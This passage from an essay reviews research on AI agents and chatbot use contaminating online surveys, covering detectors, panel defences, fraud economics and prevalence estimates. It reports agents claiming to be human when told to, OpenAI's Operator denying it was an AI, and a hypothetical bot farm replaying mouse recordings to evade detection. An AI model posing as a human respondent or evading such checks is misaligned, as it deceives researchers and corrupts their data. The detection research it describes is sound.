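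The best detectors scored roughly 0.8 to 0.9 when a model wrote each answer from the question alone. They did worse when a model only polished a person's answer. When an agent imitated a particular respondent throughout the survey, most scores fell to between 0.5 and 0.65, not much better than guessing.

The researchers got better results by looking at all of a respondent's answers together. On a survey about mental health in the technology industry, the agents typically filled in ten optional text boxes, while people typically filled in two. The agents' answers also varied less in length and stuck more closely to the question. A method combining these clues raised the average score from 0.61 to 0.75. The method needs at least five sets of answers known to come from people.

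Even so, the new method caught only 27.7% of the agents while wrongly flagging 5% of the people. The best existing detectors caught 12.0% at the same false-positive rate, but at that rate they caught more agents than the new method did on the survey with the shortest answers. In the sample of 950 people and 50 AIs, the new method would find about 14 of the AIs and flag about 48 people. Wang and colleagues recommend using it to choose responses for a closer look, not to justify refusing payment.

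Written answers are therefore most useful when a researcher has many genuine ones to compare them with, as Rilla and colleagues did. They are no use in a survey with only tick-box questions. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Guntuku, 2026) matched workers' ChatGPT histories to the studies they had taken. Half of the AI-assisted submissions involved closed answers, which the platform's AI-text detector doesn't cover.

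### Traces on the page

Other studies support Zhang and colleagues' finding that agents use a web page differently from people. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop and post on a forum. They recorded 1,000 runs from each of seven agents and 546 from 56 students. Some agents pasted their text, others repeatedly deleted and retyped it, and some clicked buttons without first moving the cursor. A program trained on these habits detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught one. However, the program's training data included examples of all seven agents, and 56 students at one university can't represent how everyone uses a mouse.

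Ordinary bot detectors struggle partly because they were designed to distinguish only humans from bots. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four such detectors and tested them on 1,025 sessions by an AI agent. Three of the four mistook between 30% and 39% of the sessions for human. Adding "AI agent" as a third category eliminated the errors, but all the sessions came from one model using one tool to control the browser, and the detectors relied on traces that this tool leaves. The human data also came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agent filled in forms and read web pages, so some of the difference between them may come from the tasks.

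In *Authenticity checks*, Prolific reports similar success with mouse tracking, which caught 94% of agents and wrongly flagged 4% of people. People averaged 85 mouse movements per page, and most agents made 6 to 10. Prolific has an interest in reporting good results, but acknowledges that the cutoffs probably need adjusting for each survey.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran three commercial browser agents on their own survey 270 times in February 2026. Perplexity's agent pasted its answers. Claude's filled in the text boxes without any of the keyboard signals that typing normally produces, which is as revealing as pasting.

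Their agents were also surprisingly honest. Google's Gemini refused to take the survey in all 90 attempts because the consent form made clear the survey was for people. When the survey included an explicit request not to use AI, Claude refused all 30 times and Perplexity's agent refused or failed in 23 of 30. The agents admitted using AI in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed. OpenAI's Operator, by contrast, had always claimed to be human in 2025.

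The difference probably comes from both the product and the prompt. Xu and Malkin mostly used simple requests such as "Fill out the survey for me". Rilla and colleagues told their agents to stay in character as a human, and only one of the nine regularly admitted to being an AI. So a direct question can catch someone who casually hands a survey to an agent, but it's little use against someone who tells the agent to lie.

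### People who use a chatbot for some answers

Zhang and colleagues warn that their tests may miss AI-assisted answering, because a person who asks a chatbot for two sentences still moves the mouse, ticks the boxes and sees the page like any other person.

Copying and pasting is the most obvious sign of AI use. Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people in July and August 2025, before browser agents were widely available. They suspected anyone of using AI who both copied a long piece of the survey and pasted in a long piece of outside text, who pasted something into every open question, or who admitted using AI. They could not confirm these suspicions, so their other results show only how well different clues agree.

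Two people who read the answers without using this rule agreed with it fairly well. They missed 11 of the respondents it flagged and suspected six others. Counting how often someone left the survey tab produced many false alarms and many misses, since people switch tabs for all sorts of reasons. Speed didn't help either, because the suspected AI users were no faster than everyone else.

An attention check that asked for the shape of a red ball was more revealing. Of the suspected AI users, 41% gave an answer longer than one word, such as a full sentence explaining that it is a sphere, compared with 6% of the others. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, compared with one of the other respondents. Neither answer proves whether an individual used AI, and a different model might produce different answers.

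On a multiple-choice comprehension question, 67% of suspected AI users answered correctly, compared with 91% of the other respondents. Current chatbots get that question right, so the suspected users were probably using AI for the written answers and clicking through the rest themselves. The old checks may still catch some of these people because they aren't paying attention to the questions they answer themselves.

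### Tests built around human limits

Another approach is to look for human weaknesses. *L'allarme* (2026), a report from the Italian news agency AGI, describes a proposal that the researcher Folco Panizza and two colleagues published in *Nature*. They suggest giving respondents probability problems, quick estimates and visual tasks under time pressure, on which a perfect answer would be suspicious. Panizza argues that machines imitate human behavior well but are much worse at imitating human errors.

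Psychologists know of many patterns in how people do tasks. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the color of the ink a word is printed in, and they are slower when the word "red" appears in blue. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) compares 97 people with 150 runs by AI agents on 30 tasks, most of them from psychology. How respondents did a task separated people from agents better than their answers did. *CogArena* (2026), a set of online experiments for testing agents, supports this finding. Agents could finish an experiment without reproducing the patterns that people reliably show.

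These tasks suit a psychology experiment, but they would take up several minutes of a political pollster's short questionnaire. They would also need the same human baseline as any other test, since some people are good at probability.

### How much of the 2025 claim still stands?

Westwood's abstract called most current detection methods obsolete, and later work supports him on the checks he tested most thoroughly. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) ran three small open-weight models, far weaker than the commercial ones Westwood used, through a survey 600 times on a single computer. The models passed the attention checks on the survey's text and image pages every time they finished.

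But the claim was too broad. Methods based on how a respondent uses the page caught every independent agent in Zhang and colleagues' study, except the one whose designer knew what to expect. Several of those methods already existed in 2025, but Westwood hadn't tested them.

Zhang and colleagues haven't completely refuted him, either. They gave an extended version of his prompt to commercial agents, which enter text in their own way, instead of running his complete program, which imitates human typing. The results from the six agents built by independent experts make it less likely that a program like his would get through, but nobody has published a trial of his complete program on Zhang's tests.

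The 2026 results may not hold for long. Rilla and colleagues ran their agents in January and February, and an earlier preprint by Zhang and colleagues reported the same false-positive rate and platform results as the October paper. Companies have released new models and agent software since then. Some of the strongest clues come from the software that operates the browser, so an ordinary product update could remove them even if the model didn't improve.

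Panda and colleagues found that a better model can weaken a defense. Their text-only agents answered picture questions by reading the labels that web designers attach to images. When the researchers replaced those labels with meaningless ones, the agents' accuracy fell to near chance. A model that could see the page regained some of that accuracy. Meaningless labels would also make the survey harder for blind people, who rely on image labels.

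New tests can replace old ones, and Zhang and colleagues recommend varying them so that nobody can prepare. Detection then depends partly on secrecy, which is awkward for scientists, who normally publish their questionnaires. Zhang and colleagues have posted their own materials online, as good research practice requires, so anyone building a new agent can study these tests first.

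## Could such an agent get into a real panel, and would it pay?

An agent that could pass those tests would still need access to surveys. On an opt-in panel, it would need an account that the panel accepts, invites to surveys and keeps paying. Westwood skipped this step by giving his program the surveys himself, which is his critics' main objection.

### The experiment nobody has run

In a critique they sent to PNAS in February 2026, Rothschild and colleagues argue that finishing a survey from a link is far easier than joining a panel and taking part repeatedly without being detected. Companies such as Prolific and CloudResearch recruit their own members and keep a record of each one. They can check a member's device, compare the member's behavior across surveys, and look for groups of accounts that act alike. An agent would have to pass these checks as well as complete the questionnaire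 convincingly.

They are right that Westwood didn't test this, and he concedes that an attacker would need accounts. But Gordon works for Prolific, which sells this kind of monitoring, and Rothschild used to advise the company. The letter lists what panels monitor without giving evidence of how well the monitoring works.

Gordon writes elsewhere that most platforms would find it "trivial" to catch an agent that had to build up an account from scratch. He supports this with a test in which five AI agents each took a Qualtrics survey 25 times and Prolific's bot check caught them every time. But like Westwood's study, the test used a single survey and did not require the agents to open an account or keep one active for months.

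Rothschild and colleagues call for testing agents inside real panels. With a panel's permission, researchers could open 100 accounts, let agents run them for six months, and count how many the panel closed. Researchers and panel companies may find it hard to cooperate, though. Westwood told Retraction Watch that he had declined to join a study Prolific was funding, and pointed to the company's financial stake in the outcome.

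Westwood doubts that panels are good at keeping intruders out, because cruder bots already get in. He cites an estimate by Research Defender, a data-quality firm, that 31% of raw survey responses are fraudulent, though not specifically because of AI. Raw responses include those that a pollster would later throw out. The estimate therefore suggests that fraudsters can easily get into some surveys, but not that they could last on a panel that watches its members closely.

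### Getting an account

Some surveys don't use a panel. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes one that opened in September 2025. The researchers planned to publicize it through professional organizations and social media, and expected about 60 responses. After three weeks they had 32, and in the fourth week the number jumped to 2,334. They suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

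A panel can put much more in an intruder's way. Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) lists what someone would need to run an agent on its own panel:

- a cell phone number from a major U.S. carrier
- personal details that match public records, such as voter registration or car ownership
- a location that stays the same from survey to survey
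- consistent answers about things like age and family size
- a record free of warnings about data quality or AI

Verasight also limits how many surveys each member can take. Prolific's chief executive describes similar barriers in *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), including "bank-grade ID verification" and more than 50 checks before anyone takes a survey. Both companies are describing their own products, and neither says how often an impostor gets through.

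Most of these hurdles have little to do with the AI's ability. Consistency is the easiest for a program like Westwood's, which already remembers its answers within a survey and could save them for the next one. A phone number costs money but isn't hard to get. Public records are a bigger problem because an invented person isn't on the voter roll, so the operator would need to steal or borrow a real person's details.

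Zhang and colleagues, who all work at universities, give the panels some independent support. They examined how the platforms with the fewest suspected AIs enroll people, and concluded that the procedures seem to prevent anyone from launching agents at scale. Anders and colleagues write that most research platforms ask for little proof that a respondent is human. Both findings can be true, since a few panels may check carefully even if most don't.

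### Bought accounts and corrupt suppliers

An operator who can't create accounts may be able to buy them. Litman's team at CloudResearch traced bad data on Mechanical Turk to people abroad and found a global industry of taking surveys for money. According to the Association for Psychological Science, people in this industry traded advice on social networks about getting into surveys, and some bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker IDs on Facebook. Westwood told the Association that people who sell accounts overseas could have tools that are almost impossible to detect.

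A bought account comes with a history, and its first owner has already passed the entry checks. The panel then has to notice that someone else is using it, perhaps from a change in device or location.

Fraudsters who work for the supplier don't have to get past its checks. In April 2025, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of eight people over $10 million of fraudulent survey data. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million* alleges that in 2014, three senior leaders of Op4G, a market research company with its own panel, decided to raise revenue by fabricating data. The conspirators allegedly recruited people they called "ants", who took surveys for a small fee while pretending to be genuine respondents. The ants received instructions on how to answer qualifying questions, how long to stay on a survey, and how to hide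 their location. Around 2018, some of the conspirators moved the operation to a new company, Slice.

Op4G and Slice often mixed the ants' answers with real ones, which they called "scrambling the eggs". The scheme fell apart after a new chief operating officer discovered it and became a whistleblower, according to Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a 'gut punch' for researchers*. Most of the clients were other market research companies, but prosecutors also listed hospitals and universities as victims. David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, scrapped the data for a federally funded study of mindfulness and collected it again, and his main findings held up. Researchers asked a journal to retract their study of young adults with cancer.

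At least four people have pleaded guilty. Ryan Stoudt, Op4G's vice president for sales, was the third, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third Man Pleads Guilty*. Frank Nappo, a senior leader at both companies, followed in August 2026, according to WZID's *Rye man pleads guilty in multi-million dollar fraud scheme* (2026).

The scheme started eight years before ChatGPT came out, and the ants described in the indictment were people. Someone who tried it today could use software instead. The checks that Rothschild and colleagues describe would not protect a buyer, because the people responsible for them would be committing the fraud.

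### When the profit disappears

Westwood suggests that the most immediate threat may come from people who want the survey fees. His program can complete a typical survey for about $0.05, and a standard survey pays $1.50. The operator would keep $1.45, a profit margin of about 97%. But that margin leaves out the cost of getting an account and the risk of losing it.

Suppose an account costs S dollars to set up, and the panel has a chance q of catching it in each survey. A panel that catches an account closes it and withholds the pay for that survey. The account then lasts an average of 1/q surveys, and its expected profit is

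profit = (1.50 × (1 − q) − 0.05) ÷ q − S

The table shows the result for some invented values of q and S:

| Chance of getting caught in each survey | Account costs $1 | Account costs $20 | Account costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $142.50 | $123.50 | $43.50 |
| 5% | $26.50 | $7.50 | −$72.50 |
| 20% | $4.75 | −$14.25 | −$94.25 |
| 50% | $0.40 | −$18.60 | −$98.60 |

The profit disappears when q reaches 1.45 ÷ (1.50 + S). If accounts cost only $1, fraud still pays slightly on a panel that catches half of all attempts. If they cost $20, the panel needs to catch only 6.7% of attempts, and at $100 only 1.4%. An imperfect detector can therefore make fraud unprofitable if lost accounts are expensive to replace.

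Cheaper AI would hardly change this. If the model were free, an account with a 5% chance of getting caught would earn only $1 more over its lifetime. But the one agent that Zhang and colleagues never caught cost $6.23 a survey, so it would lose money on surveys that pay $1.50, even if the panel had no security.

Panels can also limit how fast an account earns. An account with a 1% chance of getting caught in each survey lasts 100 surveys on average. If the panel allows five surveys a week, that takes 20 weeks, and the $123.50 comes to about $6 a week. An operator would need dozens of accounts to make a living. Gordon points out that well-run platforms allow only one account per person, and that someone who gets caught forfeits earnings and may be put on a blacklist that other platforms also use.

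Running many accounts also adds a risk, because one account can expose the others. Suppose an operator runs 50 accounts that cost $20 each, and each has a 1% chance of getting caught in each survey. If the panel catches them one at a time, the operator can expect a profit of $6,175. But if they share a device or network, catching one may expose the rest. If that happens, the group would last only two or three rounds of surveys, since the chance that all 50 get through a round is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The operator would then lose about $890.

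So the critics' argument is strong even if an AI's answers are nearly perfect, because a panel can catch the accounts without finding fault with the answers. Its strength depends on how well an operator can keep the panel from linking the accounts. New Instruments' *Who Answered This Survey?*, a newsletter essay, describes a hypothetical bot farm that records how one real person moves the mouse and clicks, then replays slightly altered versions across hundreds of accounts, each on its own virtual server. A panel might still notice that the recordings resemble one another, or that the accounts connect from data centers, the sign that exposed OpenAI's Operator in 2025.

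### Attackers who can afford a loss

A political campaign that wanted to move a poll wouldn't care about the $1.50. Reversing a one-point lead in a poll of 1,599 people takes 16 fake answers. If a panel has 100,000 members and only one in ten answers an invitation, the pollster has to invite about 16% of them. A campaign with 100 accounts that always answer would then have about 16 invited, which is enough. At $100 each, the accounts would cost $10,000.

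The campaign might also want each account to take 20 surveys first to build a believable history. If the panel caught 5% of the accounts in each survey, only 36% would remain. The campaign would therefore have to start with about 280 accounts. They would cost $28,000 minus whatever they earned, which a presidential campaign could easily afford.

A campaign would have more trouble with the planning. It would need to guess months ahead which panel a pollster would use, and everyone involved would have to keep quiet. In return, it would get a small shift in one poll, which could also have happened by chance. An unscrupulous campaign could get a bigger shift with less work by inventing a poll, as Wedgewood did.

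A foreign state could spend years preparing and would have less to fear from American courts. It could steal identities or pay residents to lend their accounts. It could also afford the agent, which costs $6.23 per completed survey, or about $100 for 16. Making fraud unprofitable is enough to discourage someone who wants survey fees, but to stop a state, the panel would have to keep the accounts out.

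Westwood cites Bob Woodward's 1987 book about the CIA as evidence that the agency has used polls to manipulate foreign elections, and thinks other intelligence services probably do the same. This makes the motive believable. But using a poll as propaganda doesn't require infiltrating a panel, and Westwood's paper gives no example of a state planting fake respondents in someone else's survey.

### When a real member sends an agent

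Identity checks can't stop a real panel member from handing a survey to her own AI agent. Maria, who let an agent answer for her while she made dinner, has a real name, phone number and address. She has only one account, so the panel has no group of accounts to discover. In the fall of 2026, millions of people gained personal agents that can browse the web and act for them, so many more panel members could now do the same.

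New Instruments calls this delegation, to distinguish it from deception by invented people. The essay argues that fraud detection is the wrong approach, because the respondent exists and just found the survey too tedious. This is a fair account of the motive, and it suggests that shorter surveys would help, but the pollster still gets a language model's guess at Maria's opinion instead of the opinion they paid for.

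Suppose Maria's account would earn her another $100 over the next year, which she would lose if she were banned. A 1% chance of a ban would then cost her about $1 on average each time she used the agent, which she might accept to save eight minutes. A 5% chance would cost her $5, and she would be better off answering the survey herself or ignoring it. So detection could discourage members from using agents even if it missed most cases, provided that members know about the risk.

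Even when researchers choose panel members in advance and accept no volunteers, a member could have an AI answer the questions. *Public opinion trends in American society* argues that this threat is much smaller than that of an AI opting into a sample. Interviewing the chosen members face to face would nearly eliminate it.

PureSpectrum, a marketplace for survey respondents, says the only AI use it has seen is by people who answer the screening questions that decide who qualifies, then hand the rest of the survey to an AI tool. It says AI can't pass the screening questions itself. That seems doubtful as a general claim, since Westwood's program easily answered questions from CloudResearch's enrollment process. PureSpectrum also says it can detect the handover from a break in the device's activity. That may work when the agent runs on another computer, but a browser with a built-in agent can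 take over on the same device.

No published study has measured how often verified members delegate whole surveys. Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing whether a panel could catch members who do. Their five tests missed a third of the attempts in which a person helped the ChatGPT Atlas agent, but they set up those attempts themselves, so the result doesn't show how common delegation is. Their survey of real platforms doesn't show this either, because a failed test looks the same whether the account belongs to a real person or an invented one.

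In a pilot study by Rilla and colleagues, 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted something, or tried to, on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have had innocent reasons, and someone who pastes a chatbot's paragraph may still have answered every other question herself.

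## How many AI respondents are in real surveys now?

Three teams have tried to count the AI respondents on the platforms where researchers buy their samples. Zhang and colleagues ran their detection tests on seven platforms. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) covered ten, using a detector from Prolific, where Gordon is a researcher. Westwood and Samuel Frederick audited a single platform for a letter that PNAS published in February 2026.

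| | Sample | Method | Share flagged | Who did it and who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 893 people on 7 platforms | five tests, first tried on 211 people in person | 6.0% (Prolific) to 41.0% (MTurk) | university researchers, no funder named |
| Gordon and colleagues | 5,200 people on 10 platforms | Prolific's bot detector | 11–16% on MTurk, at most 1% elsewhere | Prolific employees and academics, paid for by Prolific |
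| Westwood and Frederick | one platform | typing speed and pasting | about 4.4% | Westwood and a coauthor |

All three count respondents who behaved in a suspicious way. Some of those respondents are people, and some AIs may have behaved normally.

### Correcting for false alarms

Suppose a share p of a platform's respondents are AIs. The tests catch a share c of the AIs and wrongly flag a share f of the people. Then

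share failing = p × c + (1 − p) × f

and therefore

p = (share failing − f) ÷ (c − f)

On Prolific, 12 of 200 respondents (6.0%) failed at least one of Zhang's five tests, compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person. If the tests catch every AI, c is 1, and the share of AIs on Prolific is (0.060 − 0.024) ÷ (1 − 0.024), or about 3.7%. At the in-person rate, about five of 200 real people would fail, so about seven of the 12 who failed would be AIs.

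If the tests miss some AIs, the true share is higher. They missed a third of the attempts in which a person helped the ChatGPT Atlas agent. If every AI on Prolific were that hard to catch, the share would be 5.6%. If the tests caught only one AI in ten, it would be 47%. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that many AIs evaded the tests, because the one agent that always did was expensive to run.

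The same correction gives these figures for all seven platforms:

| Platform | Respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five | AI share if tests catch all AIs | AI share if tests catch two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% | 4% | 6% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% | 6% | 10% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% | 9% | 13% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% | 10% | 15% |
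| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% | 12% | 19% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 18% | 27% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% | 40% | 60% |

These samples are small. Prolific's failure rate wasn't significantly different from that of the people tested in person, and allowing for chance in both samples, its corrected share could be anywhere from zero to about 8%. The other six platforms had significantly higher failure rates than the in-person group. Most of the differences between neighboring platforms in the table could be due to chance, so they aren't a good reason to choose Verasight over CloudResearch Connect.

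The false-positive rate is another weak point, because real people probably fail more often at home than they did in person. If 6% of them fail at home, Prolific's figures are what you would expect with no AI respondents. The same rate would lower MTurk's estimated AI share only from 40% to 37%.

Only three of the 200 Prolific respondents failed the typing test, which had caught nearly every agent that worked alone. Two more failed the reverse shibboleth, and another seven failed only a test that hid an instruction in a multiple-choice question. Those nine didn't behave like any ordinary agent that Zhang and colleagues tried. They could be agents that imitate human typing, as Westwood's does, or agents with a person helping, but some are probably just people who happened to choose an unlikely answer. If only the typing failures are AIs, Prolific's share is about 1.5%. Counting only typing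 failures makes little difference on MTurk, where 37 of the 41 respondents who failed any test failed that one.

### Why Prolific's detector found so few

Gordon and colleagues recruited 13 groups of about 400 people each. Outside MTurk, the detector flagged no more than 1% of any group, or about four people. Natalia Pinzón, who studies the integrity of survey data at the University of California, Davis, and wasn't involved, told Retraction Watch that the work was "rigorous" and "well done".

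Two of the seven authors work for Prolific, and Rothschild used to advise it. The others told Retraction Watch that the company hadn't paid them. Prolific also has a financial interest in the result. Bradley, its chief executive, cites the study in an open letter to argue that the threat is still more hypothetical than empirical. In the same letter, he advertises Prolific's guarantee to pay customers twice the cost of any response in which an AI agent is detected.

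The low count includes anyone the detector flags by mistake, so it can't be wrongly flagging more than about 1% of people on those platforms. It's harder to say how many agents it misses. In Prolific's own trial, the detector caught five AI agents every time and cleared all 124 surveys completed by people. But Prolific had built one of those agents, and an agent that runs on different software might not leave the same traces. Westwood's objection matters because outsiders can't test new agents on a detector they can't use.

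The study also used only participants with high approval ratings, meaning people whose earlier work the platform considered reliable. This is sensible research practice, but it leaves out new accounts, where you would expect to find many of the fakes.

The two studies nearly agree on Prolific, going by the typing test, but differ much more elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues flagged between 8.6% and 19.6% of respondents on the five platforms other than Prolific and MTurk, while Gordon and colleagues never flagged more than 1% outside MTurk. The approval ratings may explain some of this gap, but the methods also differ. Prolific's detector looks for signs of automation in the respondent's environment, so it should not flag a person who pastes in a paragraph from a chatbot, whereas Zhang's typing test can. Prolific's detector may also miss agents that Zhang's tests catch. Running both on the same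 respondents would show whether the methods explain the gap.

Neither dataset covers the months since millions of people got personal AI agents that can use a web browser.

These studies also provide no evidence about surveys that anyone with the link can answer, such as the podiatry survey that was flooded in its fourth week. A single determined operator can push the AI share of such a survey to almost any level.

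### Odd reaction times and Westwood's own count

Westwood and Frederick were replying to a letter, *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, in which Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) claimed to have found signs of bots in an experiment. The experiment measured reaction times in milliseconds rather than survey answers. Psychologists had assumed that such experiments were safe, because a bot would have to imitate the timing of human perception and movement.

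The 39 participants came from Prolific and did a Posner cueing task, in which a cue suggests where a target will appear and the participant responds to the target as fast as possible. The team simulated a simple bot by drawing reaction times at random from a bell curve with the same average and spread as the real data. They then looked for participants who resembled it in three ways:

- People's reaction times usually have a long tail of slow responses, but the bot's were symmetrical.
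- People usually vary more in conditions where they are slower, but the bot didn't.
- A person's slow responses tend to come in runs, but each of the bot's was independent of the last.

Several participants resembled the bot on at least one of these. They didn't all show the same signs, which the team took to mean that some bots are more sophisticated than others. But ordinary variation between people would look the same. The team had no comparison group of verified humans, so it couldn't measure how often a real person lacks one of these features. Zhang and colleagues collected that baseline for their tests.

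In a reply titled *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, Chetverikov (2026) reanalyzed the data alongside an offline dataset from a similar task and concluded that the concerns were unfounded and that unusual reaction times don't imply a bot. Chetverikov also argued that building a bot for one particular task wouldn't be worth the money.

In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel's group calls Chetverikov's demonstration convincing and agrees that its own markers can't establish that bots were present. But the group also made videos of bots, created with prompts alone, completing three typical experiments. That undercuts the argument about cost, since nobody needs to program a bot for each task any more. The videos are still only evidence of what bots can do, and there is now no good reason to think that any of the 39 participants was a bot.

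In their reply, *Empirical evidence that AI survey contamination is real and substantial*, Westwood and Frederick looked for unusual typing speeds and pasting on one platform. According to Guntuku and four coauthors, who compared published estimates, Westwood and Frederick projected that a contamination rate of 4.4% would inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points. The 4.4% is presumably the rate they found, because it fits the "at least 4%" that Westwood had given Mother Jones a month earlier.

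The projection that AI respondents making up 4.4% of a sample would move a result by 2.3 points holds only if their answers differ from everyone else's by about 52 points. The program's excess effect in Westwood's experiment on attacking a democracy was 24 points, which would move the result by only about one point. Some questions, such as the one about who benefits from trade with China, do produce gaps as large as 52 points, but most don't.

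Rothschild and colleagues object that the reply doesn't include the questionnaire or explain how respondents were sampled or how the data were analyzed. Without those details, they argue, nobody can tell whether the rate reflects AI or a flaw in the method. They also think the rate is inflated, because there is no indication that Westwood and Frederick first used established methods to discourage and filter out chatbot answers.

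I would put more weight on the missing details.

The complaint about filtering matters less, because measuring how much AI reaches a survey means counting AI responses before removing them. But readers can't check what the 4.4% consists of. Westwood described his flagged responses as nonhuman, while Guntuku's team treats the same letter as an estimate of AI assistance. A test based on typing and pasting can flag both someone who pastes in a chatbot's paragraph and someone who has a chatbot answer the whole survey.

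### Are the flagged respondents AI at all?

Researchers have mistaken people for machines before. In *The burden for high-quality online data collection lies with researchers*, Cuskley and Sulik (2024) disputed the 2022 study that blamed bots for nearly all its Mechanical Turk data. Sulik told the Association for Psychological Science that the study had used raw data without basic quality checks, counted people who quit partway through, and assumed that anyone who failed an attention check was a bot. He expects 5% to 10% of the data to be junk, depending on the platform. Sulik also coauthored the Prolific study with Gordon.

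Litman's team traced suspicious accounts to people in India by asking them to name an eggplant. The team also found human habits in their answers. The respondents said yes more often than no, as people do when they want to qualify for more surveys. They also guessed a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number, which is a well-known human bias. A script that picks answers at random would not show these habits, but a language model might well reproduce them, so the video interviews are still the best evidence that the respondents were human.

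Litman's studies ran from 2018 to 2023, before AI agents that could take a survey were widely available. The studies can't show who is behind MTurk accounts now, but they are a good reason not to assume that a strange respondent is an AI.

Gordon and colleagues doubt that even the MTurk respondents they flagged were using language models. Those respondents gave inconsistent answers, understood little and were often dishonest, while three AI chatbots that the team ran through the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. The flagged respondents looked more like the crude scripts that have troubled online surveys for decades.

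On MTurk in the summer of 2025, however, Xu and Malkin flagged 41 of 49 respondents (83.7%) using a rule based on copying, pasting and admitting to AI use. They found no browser agents, so the flagged respondents were apparently people using chatbots. Two-fifths of the MTurk respondents had internet addresses closely related to another respondent's, which may mean they were working together. None of the Prolific respondents had such addresses.

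Estimates for MTurk run from 11% to 84%, depending on whether researchers look for automation or for pasted text. Scripts and people who paste text could both fail Zhang's typing test, and its 41% may include many of each. Researchers would want to exclude both, but the 41% can't be taken as the share of AI agents.

Zhang and colleagues show that keeping respondents who failed the tests can change a survey's results. At the end of their survey, they asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Respondents who failed the tests rated it 2.47 on average, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. MTurk respondents averaged 2.33, far above the 0.86 from people tested in person. After the team removed everyone who had failed, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

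Working backward from those averages gives a mean rating of about 3.9 for the MTurk respondents who failed. Language models could have produced those ratings, but they could equally be the honest opinions of people who use AI to take surveys and see nothing wrong with it. In that case, removing these respondents would bring MTurk closer to the in-person group partly by deleting people who disagree with it. The result shows that flagged respondents can shift an average a long way, but you would expect them to on a question about AI use.

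### People who ask a chatbot for help

Estimates of AI-assisted answering vary even more, from 1% to 45% on Prolific alone. Much of the variation comes from what researchers count.

The 45% is the rate of copying and pasting in Rilla and colleagues' pilot study. Some answers were obviously written by AI, including one whose author claimed not to "experience confusion in the same way humans do". But in Xu and Malkin's study, about 31% of respondents copied or pasted at least once, and only 23% met the stricter rule for suspected AI use. Xu and Malkin describe the 45% as an upper bound.

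Another widely quoted figure comes from a 2024 survey of about 800 Prolific users by Stanford researcher Janet Xu and two colleagues, in which 34% said they had used tools like ChatGPT to answer survey questions (Zulkey, 2024). That figure includes anyone who had ever done so, whether once in 500 surveys or every time.

Estimates for particular studies are lower. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) recorded the keystrokes of 928 people in three Prolific studies between May and July 2025. They flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer, then checked by hand whether the person could have typed it. About 9% couldn't have typed their answers, even though the researchers had taken steps to discourage cheating.

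The flagged participants outscored the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. They were also more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant, which may mean that some were hiding their location. Asher and colleagues estimate that this much undetected cheating could shrink a study's effects by 10%. Westwood's program instead enlarged the effect in his experiment on military strikes, so the direction of the error depends on the task.

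In Xu and Malkin's three Prolific groups, the rule flagged four of 50 people in a five-minute survey, one of 50 in a ten-minute version, and nobody in a group that had been asked not to use AI. That is five of 150 people, or about 3%. The groups are so small that the differences between them could be chance.

Guntuku's team is the only one to have observed the behavior directly. They matched the chat histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to 712,930 study submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. They then used a language model to identify submissions where ChatGPT had contributed to an answer. It flagged 7,100, or 1.0%, and the rate didn't detectably rise over the three years. Foundations and a Pennsylvania state health fund supported the work, and the team declares no competing interests.

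The workers sent ChatGPT a message of any kind during only 1.76% of submissions, so the rate of ChatGPT use for the study can't be higher than that, even if the model misjudged which messages were about the study. The team could have missed more use of other chatbots, because about three-quarters of the workers used one more than once a month and the team didn't have those histories. People who secretly rely on AI may also have been less willing to donate their records. But the study included only regular ChatGPT users, which should push the rate up.

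The same data show why asking people whether they have ever used AI gives such a high number. Although only 1% of submissions involved ChatGPT, 68% of the workers had used it at least once. They had taken an average of about 1,750 studies each, so almost anyone tempted to use it had many chances. Most of the assisted submissions came from the 21 heaviest users, who averaged about 217 each, while the other 387 workers averaged fewer than seven.

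Workers also seem to underreport their AI use. In July 2026, Guntuku's team asked about 500 other Prolific workers directly, and 11% said they had ever used AI to help complete a study. The team gave another 2,000 a list experiment, which lets people admit to something without stating it directly. Some saw three harmless statements and reported how many were true of them, while others saw the same three plus one about using AI. The difference between the two groups' average counts put the share who had used AI at 14%, not significantly higher than the 11% who said so when asked directly. Both figures are far below the 68% in the chat histories, though the workers who donated those were all regular ChatGPT users. In a separate Prolific survey, *Hybrid Panels* (2026), only 6% of respondents said they used AI to write answers or choose options, and 73% said they didn't use it at all.

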